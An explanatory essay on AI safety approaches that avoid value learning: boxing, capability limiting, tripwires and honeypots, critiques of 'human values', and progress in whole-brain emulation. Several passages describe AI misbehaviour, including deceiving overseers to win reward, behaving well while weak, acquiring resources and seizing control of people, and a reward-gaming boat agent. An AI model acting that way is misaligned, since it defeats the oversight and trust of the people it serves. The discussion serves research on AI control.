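# AI safety without learned human values: whole-brain emulation, boxing and capability limiting

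## Three ways to seek safety without teaching an AI human values

Whole-brain emulation, boxing and capability limiting are three ways to keep advanced AI systems safe without teaching them what people value. Whole-brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. Such a model might predict what a person would do or approve of, or serve as the AI itself. Boxing, also called containment, means confining an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few chosen channels, such as a text screen. Capability limiting means restricting a system's knowledge, skills, computing power or scope of action so that it cannot do much damage, whatever its goals are.

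Most work on AI safety instead aims at alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what its makers or people in general want. In *Literature Review*, a 2019 survey of what safety researchers had written about human values, Turchin and Denkenberger describe the main approach as the idea that a future AI will learn those values and so come to share them. They also found that the 22 authors they covered held conflicting theories of what human values are. The three strategies are meant for cases where the main approach fails, either because an AI system cannot learn human values or because there are no definite values to learn.

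### Value learning

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want or approve of from their behaviour, statements or feedback, and act on it. The case for it starts from how bad people are at specifying what they want. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, uses the example of the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Because people come to harm all the time, a sufficiently powerful robot might follow this law to the letter by putting everyone into an artificial coma. Its makers could add a clause about comas, but they could not foresee every other odd reading, any more than the drafters of ordinary statutes can. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a real but harmless case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game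 went round in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning, because its designers had specified the reward slightly wrongly.

A value learner treats the goal as something it does not yet know. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the method in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about controlling machines far more intelligent than people, and the online forum LessWrong ran a reading group that summarised the book week by week. As the group's guide *Superintelligence 21* sets it out, the system assigns a probability to each way the world might be and, given each of those, a probability to each candidate account of what is valuable. It then picks the action with the highest expected value. In symbols, the score of an action *a* is

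Σ P(*w* | *a*) × P(*v* | *w*) × *v*(*w*),

summed over all possible worlds *w* and all candidate value functions *v*, where *v*(*w*) is how good world *w* is according to *v*.

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old letters. It assigns a 90 per cent probability to the owner being mildly glad to have them gone (+1) and a 10 per cent probability to the owner treasuring them (−20). Throwing them out has an expected value of 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1, while leaving them alone has a value of 0. The robot therefore leaves them, and has a reason to ask the owner. A robot whose only goal was to clear clutter would have thrown them away.

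Evidence about human values can come from several sources. Everitt and his co-authors describe inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out a reward function by watching an expert. One such system learned acrobatic helicopter flight from a human pilot and became better at it than the pilot. In another method, a person compares short video clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learns a reward function from the comparisons.

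This differs from simply rewarding a system for good behaviour. If an owner calls certain actions "friendly", an ordinary reinforcement learner may come to seek the word itself, even by tricking the owner. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, and a word obtained by trickery is worthless as evidence. One member of the reading group doubted that this difference would survive in practice, because the training data contain only the labels, which fit "make the owner say it" as well as they fit the intended lesson. Another replied that the problem goes away if the system's model treats the label as a result of an action being good, not as what makes it good. That seems right, but someone still has to give the system that model.

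The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a critique of Bostrom that *Superintelligence 20* reproduces at length, called an understanding of ordinary ethics one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to know what people consider moral, and that its makers could then tell it to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. The people must be dead so that the machine cannot change their opinions, though a reader pointed out that it could still rewrite their biographies. Today's language models can describe common moral opinion in some detail, which supports the first half of Davis's argument. Bostrom disagrees with the second half, that a system which understands morality will be easy to make follow it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with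 more or less any goal, and if so, understanding morality is not enough to make a system follow it.

### Controlling what a system can do, or choosing what it wants

In chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a sponsor hires people who may not do what the sponsor wants. Advanced AI adds a second such problem, because the developers are building a machine that may not do what they want. Watching how the machine behaves is not enough to solve this, since a badly motivated system might behave well while it is weak. Bostrom therefore sorts safety methods into two classes: capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants.

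The guide to the first half of the chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, covers four kinds of capability control, including boxing, stunting and tripwires. Boxing minimizes contact between the system and the world. It cannot remove all contact, because a system that affects nothing is useless and small unplanned interactions are hard to eliminate. Stunting limits the system's abilities, for instance by keeping information from it. But a strong system may infer a great deal from little information, and one weak enough to be safe may not be worth running. Tripwires are tests that developers run without the system's knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. Developers can add a honeypot, which is a temptation that only a badly motivated system would give in to.

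Incentive methods don't quite fit with these. Developers arrange the system's environment so that it benefits from cooperating, perhaps by locking rewards cryptographically so that it cannot take them on its own. This changes which actions serve the system's goals but leaves the goals and its abilities unchanged.

Boxing is therefore clearly a form of capability control, and so is most capability limiting, which is roughly what Bostrom calls stunting. Tripwires back up both methods because they can detect when a box or a limit has failed, though they don't confine an AI themselves.

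Value learning falls under motivation selection, which *Superintelligence 14* also divides into four methods. Developers can specify the right goals directly, as Asimov's laws are meant to do. They can give the system a procedure for working out what people would want, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity. They can start with a creature whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent (augmentation). Or they can give the system goals that concern only a small part of the world (domesticity).

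Domesticity somewhat blurs the line between capability control and motivation selection, because a system with narrow goals can look much like one with narrow powers from outside. The standard example is an oracle, a confined AI system that only answers questions. Confining it is capability control, giving it the sole goal of answering questions is motivation selection, and a careful designer would want both. Danaher explains that the goal might not be enough, because a machine whose only goal is to give correct answers has a reason to acquire vast resources for checking them. The goal would limit the machine's effect on the world only if the machine's concept of a small effect matched its makers' concept.

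Bostrom regards capability control as a stopgap and expects that developers will eventually have to choose an AI's motives. One reason to agree, according to the guide to chapter 9, is that a box or a tripwire only delays a dangerous system, and a less careful group may release another in the meantime. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained system could do useful work, including work that leads to a more stable situation. Bostrom is firmer about timing and, according to an article by Danaher at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thinks either class of method has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, was not persuaded and thought Bostrom had given too little attention to cutting off the power, if necessary by shutting down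 the power station.

### Where brain emulation fits

Bostrom discusses whole-brain emulation first as part of a forecast and later as a safety method. Early in the book, as the guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains, it is one of the possible routes to superintelligence, alongside writing intelligent algorithms by hand. In chapter 9 it is the main example of augmentation, because an emulated person would probably start out with human desires. Bostrom counts this as motivation selection, but a commenter on the reading group's guide pointed out that the developers don't select any motives; they accept the ones the person already has and trust that those are good.

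Chapter 12 describes another use of emulation, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The AI's goal is whatever a particular virtual human would report as his values if he had a great deal of computing power and could copy himself. Christiano specifies this virtual human mathematically, as the simplest system that matches detailed data about a real person. The scheme is a form of value learning, because the emulation defines what the AI is trying to learn rather than serving as the AI or restraining it.

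Emulation also does not limit what a system can do. An emulated person on fast hardware could do more than the original, and anyone who wanted to control its capabilities would have to box it like any other program. Everitt and his co-authors discuss emulation under "value specification", the problem of giving a system the right goals, and leave boxing and tripwires to a final heading called "Other". Most ways of dividing up the subject would therefore not list emulation with boxing and capability limiting.

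Alexey Turchin listed these three approaches at the end of a 2019 essay. He argued that "human values" are useful descriptions of behaviour, not real objects, and recommended that safety researchers either replace the idea with something better or use it very cautiously. He wrote that approaches that do not use it may deserve more attention, and gave full brain models, boxing and capability limiting as examples. Brain models are included as a way to predict people. Value learning assumes that a person's values are much simpler than the person's whole brain, and Turchin reasoned that if they are not, the best way to predict the person is to model the brain. The only thing the three approaches have in common is that none requires the AI to learn a separate list or function called "human values". Turchin announced a further piece on approaches of this kind, which he and Denkenberger listed in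 their survey as "to be published".

### Strong and weak senses of "without human values"

Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, has objected that methods of this sort need some human values to work at all. Whether these strategies leave human values out depends on what the phrase means. In the strong sense, nobody uses information about what people want when choosing the task, designing and training the system, setting its limits or judging whether the result is safe. In the weak sense, the AI system itself need not learn what people want, though its designers may know it and rely on it when they decide what to build and what to forbid.

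An AI system might be allowed to output only chess moves. Its designers give it the rules and the goal of checkmate, and it trains by playing against itself, so it never sees a human game. A separate program checks each output and discards anything that isn't a legal move. Nothing in this system represents anybody's wishes, and it lacks human values in the weak sense. Its goal hardly matters either, provided the restriction holds, because even if training had gone wrong and left it with a drive to acquire computers, it could still only move pieces.

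Limiting a machine to chess moves does not avoid human values in the strong sense, because its designers had to know what people mind to decide that a chess move is harmless and a bank transfer is not. Stating the limit in physical terms would not remove this dependence. A choice among thirty legal moves carries about five bits of information, so the designers could cap the output at five bits a turn without referring to anyone's preferences. But they would still be choosing five bits rather than five million to prevent certain outcomes, which are bad because of what they do to people.

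The designers of a system restricted to chess need to know very little about human values, and almost nobody would dispute what they need to know. They need to know more as the system's output becomes more useful. A system that may output only medical advice is also restricted, but whoever writes the restriction has to determine which risks patients would accept and what they would want a doctor to tell them.

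The weak sense can also fail in the chess example. Christiano has proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to loading values into an AI. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A chess machine built this way would still output only legal moves, though it might play somewhat worse because, as Christiano acknowledges, the overseer cannot always see that a good move is good. But to choose any move, it would have to predict a person's approval, and a system that infers what somebody approves of and acts on it is doing value learning, even if it only ever plays chess.

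## The argument that human values are a poor target

Most of Turchin's 2019 essay is an attack on the idea that people have values for an AI system to learn. He works through dozens of assumptions hidden in that idea. They come down to five premises about human values and one about value learning:

1. Human values are useful descriptions of what people do, not objects in the brain.
2. They predict behaviour badly.
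3. They conflict with one another and change over time.
4. They are not good by default, and even the good ones are not safe for a powerful system to maximise.
5. Nobody can separate them from the rest of a person's mind.
6. Value learning works only if each person has a finite, stable and morally good set of data that predicts the person's choices.

If all six claims are true, value learning aims at something that doesn't exist, and safety should rest on something else. Turchin's recommendation is milder, but only this stronger conclusion would justify giving up on value learning.

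### Whether the brain contains values

Turchin compares values to a mountain with several summits. One observer may count one mountain where another, looking in finer detail, counts three, and neither is wrong. A utility function that a programmer has put into a machine, by contrast, exists independently of the observer. Turchin argues that human values would exist in that way only if some region of the brain held them as explicit rules, and he thinks no region does.

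Neuroscientists have looked for a single scale of value in the brain. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that economic models assume people compare options on such a scale, so one would expect to find it somewhere in the nervous system. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes good evidence for it. Activity in the striatum and in part of the frontal lobe (the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex) rises with the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, faces and scenery. In one study, activity in part of this area tracked the rate at which people would trade money for a look at an attractive face.

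The evidence that these regions control choice is less clear. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, experiments that damaged or silenced the orbitofrontal cortex had conflicting effects on choices, and similar value signals appear in several other regions.

The brain contains measurable signals of value, but they concern the options a person or animal faces at the time. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons that respond to an odour paired with a certain juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it. This is what one would expect if the neurons tracked a passing want. Nobody has found a comparable signal for a lasting value such as honesty, so Turchin's first premise is largely right.

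It also matters less than he suggests. A person's knowledge of French isn't stored in a single place in the brain either, and two linguists might describe it with two different grammars. An examiner can still test that knowledge, and some descriptions of it are plainly wrong. A value learner needs a description that stays accurate in new cases, whether or not it matches an object in the brain.

### Whether values predict what people do

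Turchin's evidence that values predict behaviour badly comes mostly from social psychology, by way of Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett's book *The Person and the Situation*. His main example is an experiment with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked each student to prepare a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record it, telling some that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

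Sixty-three per cent of the students with time to spare offered some kind of help, compared with 45 per cent of the middle group and 10 per cent of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no significant difference. The students' type of religiosity, which Darley and Batson had measured beforehand with questionnaires, did not predict who would help.

The percentages fit small groups of 8, 22 and 10 students, in which case the famous 10 per cent was one student. The correlation between hurry and helping was only −0.37, so even hurry left most of the variation in helping unexplained. Personality also mattered for slower decisions. Among the 16 students who helped, those with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on helping after the man had told them he was fine.

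Turchin also cites Ross and Nisbett's ceiling of about 0.3 on the correlation between a person's traits, or past behaviour, and what that person does in a new situation. Suppose half of a group score high on kindness, and half of the group stop to help a stranger. A correlation of 0.3 then means that 65 per cent of the high scorers stop, against 35 per cent of the low scorers. An AI system that predicted each person's behaviour from the score would be wrong about a third of the time.

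Psychologists have argued about this figure for decades. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* finds that the claims of "situationists", who hold that situations matter more than traits, are weaker when examined closely. The chapter's summary, *Wrapping It Up*, adds that a fair reading of the research shows behavior is more predictable than situationists admit, and that better methods increase this predictability.

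One such method is averaging. The figure of 0.3 concerns one act on one occasion, when mood, distraction and luck all play a part. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein showed for several kinds of behaviour that reliability climbs as researchers average over more occasions, a result that *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports alongside similar findings. A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If a person's acts on any two occasions correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *k* acts correlate at

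*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.3 and ten acts in each set, this comes to 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were right, because traits predict little about what someone does at a given moment but much about how that person typically acts over long periods.

Averages would be enough for many uses of AI. Turchin accepts that a manufacturer can profit from knowing that 80 per cent of customers prefer red T-shirts to green ones. But he worries about rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether people should upload their minds to computers. Epstein's finding does not resolve this worry, because nobody has a record of similar choices to average over.

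Another problem with using these experiments against value learning is that people can fail to act on values they hold. When Darley and Batson interviewed the hurried students afterwards, almost all mentioned that the man might have needed help. Some had not realised this as they passed him. Others arrived looking anxious, having had to choose between the man and an experimenter who was relying on them to be on time. Darley and Batson put this down to "conflict, rather than callousness". An AI system that inferred from the students' behaviour that they did not care about sick strangers would have been wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that behaviour is a poor guide to values, but it gives little reason to think that people have no values for an AI system to learn.

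Turchin also relies on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. He presents it as a case of a situation overwhelming people's declared values. In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier showed from the experiment's archives that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. The guards' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a prison-like situation does by itself, and Turchin's case for the premise would be stronger without this example.

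### Values that conflict, change or do harm

Most people would agree that values conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger's survey repeats Armstrong's example of someone who does not want to live past a hundred but who will, every year, want to live another year. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option but still not be indifferent between them, since a small improvement to one would not settle the choice.

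This is a serious difficulty for any method that stores values as a utility function, which gives every outcome a single number and so makes every pair of outcomes comparable. One alternative, proposed by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, models a decision in three stages. The person first judges the options by several separate standards, then weighs those judgements against each other as far as possible, and then acts. Where the weighing gives no answer, the model does not rank the options, and an assistant could hand the choice back to the person.

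Changes in values are harder to deal with. An AI system that serves someone for years will influence what that person wants, and it could make its job easier by encouraging desires that take little effort to satisfy. To prevent this, its designers would have to say which changes are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to do so.

Turchin's fourth premise has two parts. The first is that some people's values are cruel. This is true, and it means that somebody has to choose among values rather than just copy them. The second is that values keep each other in check. A desire to consume and a desire to leave a small ecological footprint are fairly harmless together in one person, but a powerful machine with only the desire to consume would use up everything it could reach, and a machine with only the desire for a small footprint might try to stop existing.

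An AI with the right values could also be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that knows exactly what a person wants and can override their decisions. Because people make mistakes, they get less of what they want than a perfect planner would. Suppose that, left alone, someone achieves 70 out of a possible 100 by their own standards. An AI that maximises this score does better by taking control and making the person act perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the model leaves out any value the person places on self-determination, and adding it would change the calculation. Still, the example supports Turchin's claim that maximising is unsafe. One could respond by building systems that learn values without maximising them.

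Turchin's fifth premise starts from the vagueness of short statements of values. "I like poetry" could describe someone who writes it for an hour a day or someone who reads Byron twice a year. He argues that filling in all the details would mean reproducing the whole brain, which is why he is interested in brain models. An exact description might well need that much detail. But people choose suitable presents for each other with far less, so the premise is more convincing about complete descriptions than about useful ones.

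### Why behaviour alone cannot show what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann give a much more precise version of the worry that values do not come apart from the rest of the mind. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy π lists what the person would do in every situation. The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including intelligence, habits and biases. The three fit together as

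*p*(*R*) = π.

An AI can learn a person's policy π by watching them, but to help them it needs their reward function *R*, so it must split π into a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Their short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

A student like those in the seminary experiment can serve as an example. The student stops for the man when there is time and walks on when late, and the AI knows this for certain. At least four explanations fit:

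| Explanation | What the student wants | How the student chooses | How an AI should help a late student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To stop when there is time and to walk on when late | Takes the action with the higher reward | Leave the student alone |
| Anti-rational | To walk on when there is time and to stop when late | Takes the action with the lower reward | Make the student stop |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | It makes no difference |
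| Distracted | To stop in both cases | Takes the action with the higher reward, but overlooks the man when late | Point out the man |

The rational student has a reward of 1 for stopping when there is time and for walking on when late, and 0 for the other two actions. The anti-rational student has −1 wherever the rational student has 1, and always picks the action with the lower reward. The indifferent student has 0 everywhere. All three behave the same way, so the AI could not tell them apart even if it watched the student in every possible situation. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

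Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits the evidence can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The first three explanations in the table come very close to that minimum. The program for the rational explanation needs only the policy, an instruction to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational explanation needs little more than two additional minus signs.

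The explanation that most people would accept probably needs a longer program, because it has to state which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. The policy alone does not contain this information. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would need such details. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, an explanation 40 bits longer than another starts out about a trillion times less likely.

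This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The problem of the minus signs does not depend on it. The correct explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity cannot reliably choose between them. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but they would already have to know the correct explanation to do so.

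Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope of learning values. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a few simple ones might be enough. Armstrong has suggested that regret carries information about what people really want. If the late student later regrets walking on, this would be evidence for the fourth explanation and against the first. Turchin and Denkenberger object that a person might regret every choice, in which case regret would not show what that person wants.

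Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest another assumption, which they call resource rationality. It treats people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, so that many apparent biases are reasonable shortcuts. This excludes a planner that always picks the worst option, because such a planner does not use its resources sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals. This second objection applies to versions that explain biases by the conditions in which people evolved, but less clearly to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version, which uses the assumption to interpret failed plans and mistaken reasoning.

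Looking inside the person's head might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player called Alice who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls either way, but her reasoning is different, and anyone who could read it would know which she wanted. To read it in a real brain, though, they would first have to know what the brain's signals mean.

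### How much an AI system needs to know

The sixth premise, about what value learning requires, is the weakest. One reader of Turchin's essay asked whether an AI really needs a complete and stable account of a person's values. Almost everyone almost always wants to avoid injury and not to lose the people they love, and a system that reliably respected a few dozen such wishes would avoid most of the worst outcomes. Turchin replied that the list would be hard to make complete and safe, and that a machine would misread short instructions if it did not understand their context.

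Language models have weakened the second half of that reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that by imitating human writing, these models may learn roughly what words such as "helpful" or "honest" mean, which would explain why they often use such words appropriately. The researchers also warned in 2024 that language models had trouble combining concepts and would model people poorly on their own. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so the concern about combining concepts is now weaker.

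Learning from text also avoids some of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found. In novels, advice columns and court judgments, people often explain what others wanted and where they went wrong. A system that learns to predict this writing will pick up the assumptions behind it, and would probably explain the late student's behaviour much as a human reader would. The theorem still holds, because the system's designers must assume that those explanations are correct, but this is a single assumption and is easy to state.

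Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a model trained on both sets of explanations will learn both. A system may also know what people value without acting on it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target. They argue that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A good assistant, for instance, does not claim to be certain what its user wants, and it helps the user think through hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm other people.

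They think developers already do something like this. Companies that pay people to compare a chatbot's answers ask which answer is more helpful or more truthful, not which would make the rater's own life go better. Much of Turchin's argument doesn't apply to standards like these, because people can write them down, debate them and revise them without having to extract them from anyone's brain or behaviour. An assistant still has to find out what each user wants, but a mistake about this does less damage if the assistant's other standards stop it from acting drastically on it.

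Standards for a role are still human values in a broad sense, since they reflect what people think an assistant ought to do. Turchin argues that most values belong to societies more than to individuals, so he could accept the proposal with little change to his position. The proposal would not satisfy anyone who wants a machine to decide humanity's future, because no existing role includes that task.

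Turchin's argument is strongest against a system that would have to work out everything people value and then reshape the world to match. Such a system would need to resolve conflicts that people have not resolved themselves, in situations unlike any in its evidence, and small errors could have enormous effects. His premises about conflict, change and maximising are good reasons not to build it, but much weaker reasons against an assistant that has learned what most people want in ordinary cases, keeps to a role and leaves hard choices to its users. Turchin comes close to saying this himself, since he thinks that most tasks do not need highly general AI and that alignment is really necessary only for a system meant to stop others from building dangerous ones.

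Even for the ambitious system, the final step to "something else" needs a separate argument. Even if value learning failed, a brain model could still be inaccurate or a box insecure, and Armstrong's objection that both approaches also need some human values would still apply.

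## What a whole-brain model is and how far the work has come

A brain model can be wrong, just as a learned list of values can, so the case for using one depends on how closely it matches a brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of match in their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation, the first detailed one published. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain when given the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does this through the same internal causes as the brain, down to some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction.

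One example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different brains could have written the same pages. If someone asks about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or find that there isn't one.

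Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or it may also have to include individual proteins, hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types, at least a simple electrical model of each neuron, and a timescale fine enough for single spikes. "Nearly all" means 90 per cent of neurons in the full report and 95 per cent in the project's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). A model can meet this minimum and still be inaccurate. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, the physician Max Schons, who led the project, says a viable emulation also needs hormones and similar signals, some non-neuronal cells, and plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons through which a brain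 learns. No existing model has everything on his list.

### From brain tissue to a running model

The work starts with a dead brain, which researchers fix with chemicals and cut into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. They then photograph every section with an electron microscope. With image points 10 nanometres apart, the images of a fruit fly's brain take up about 80 terabytes and those of a mouse's about an exabyte, which is a million terabytes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so that synapses become visible under an ordinary light microscope. Researchers can also stain chosen proteins in the swollen tissue, whereas electron microscope images show very little about molecules.

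Software then follows each neuron from section to section. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. PATHFINDER, a Google Research tracing tool trained to recognise what real neurons look like, reduces this proofreading about eightyfold. The non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of protein labels, so that software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell.

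The finished map is a connectome. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes it as a very large table *A*, in which the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The entries can also carry a sign, positive if neuron *j* excites neuron *i* and negative if *j* inhibits *i* (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

To make this table run, modellers must give each neuron a rule of behaviour. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage rises as excitation arrives and leaks back towards a resting level when the excitation stops. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to, and its voltage resets. Between spikes, the voltage *V*<sub>i</sub> of neuron *i* follows the equation

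*τ* d*V*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = (*V*<sub>rest</sub> − *V*<sub>i</sub>) + *w* Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*).

Here *τ* sets how slowly the voltage leaks away, *s*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) is the signal from neuron *j*'s recent spikes, and *w* is the effect of a single synapse.

Suppose *τ* is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, and a steady input would eventually push the voltage 10 millivolts above rest. The neuron reaches its threshold after 20 × ln(10/3), or about 24 milliseconds, so it fires roughly 40 times a second. If its synapses are 40 per cent weaker, the same input pushes the voltage only 6 millivolts above rest and the neuron never fires. The connectome is identical in both cases, because it records the number of synapses but not their strength.

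Mineault lists other things missing from the table, including the delay at each synapse and each neuron's electrical properties. The delay matters because two inputs may set off a spike if they arrive together but not if they arrive 30 milliseconds apart. A neuron's electrical properties depend on dozens of types of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. Modellers take some of these values from earlier experiments, guess others, and adjust the rest until the model's activity resembles recordings from living animals.

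Passive recordings are often not enough to fit a model correctly in this way, because different combinations of synaptic strengths and neuron properties can produce much the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch individual neurons on or off and measure what changes. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem in learning values from behaviour, where many explanations fit the same evidence.

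A connectome is a record of one moment, after death, and it also lacks the rules of plasticity, by which synapses grow, weaken or disappear. A model without those rules could at best behave like an animal that learned nothing after the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on a scale from fixed connections, through brief changes in synaptic strength, to the growth and pruning of connections. They found no substantial data on plasticity in larval zebrafish.

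The last step is to give the model a body, real or simulated, so that its actions change what it senses next. Without one, researchers can compare the model's neural activity with an animal's but cannot see whether that activity would produce sensible behaviour.

### What the worm's wiring map did not explain

Progress differs greatly between animals. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

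| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Most neurons recorded individually at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 80 per cent, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Neurons in the upper third of the brain |
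| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 per cent of the brain | About a hundred |

Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm since 1986. The first one took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand, and combined sections from five animals. The continued lack of a faithful model of so small an animal suggests that wiring alone is not enough. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls, but not one that learns or finds its way by smell and temperature.

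In 2023 Randi and colleagues found one reason. They used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring map predicts. Neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses, which can affect cells that the neurons aren't directly connected to. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation of the worm includes them.

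A shortage of recordings is another reason. A crawling worm twists into so many shapes that software loses track of its neurons, and researchers have never recorded the whole nervous system at once. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Reaching their goal of about two minutes (180 time steps) would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

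The most complete worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in detail and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its developers optimised its connection strengths so that the network would reproduce recorded activity. Matching those recordings is therefore weaker evidence than correctly predicting something new would be.

Results from the zebrafish larva are more encouraging. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem and built a very simple model from the wiring. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. In this circuit, at least, wiring accounts for much of what the neurons do across individuals. Another team has recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish during nine tasks and is now mapping the same fish's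 connectome, which will allow a direct test of how much of a brain's activity follows from its wiring.

### The fruit fly and the claim of an upload

A model published in 2024 by Philip Shiu and colleagues is the best evidence that a connectome can predict how a whole brain works. It includes more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. Every neuron follows the integrate-and-fire rule with the same threshold, delay and leak. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, the *w* in the equation above, which is the only quantity the researchers fitted. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a particular feeding neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate.

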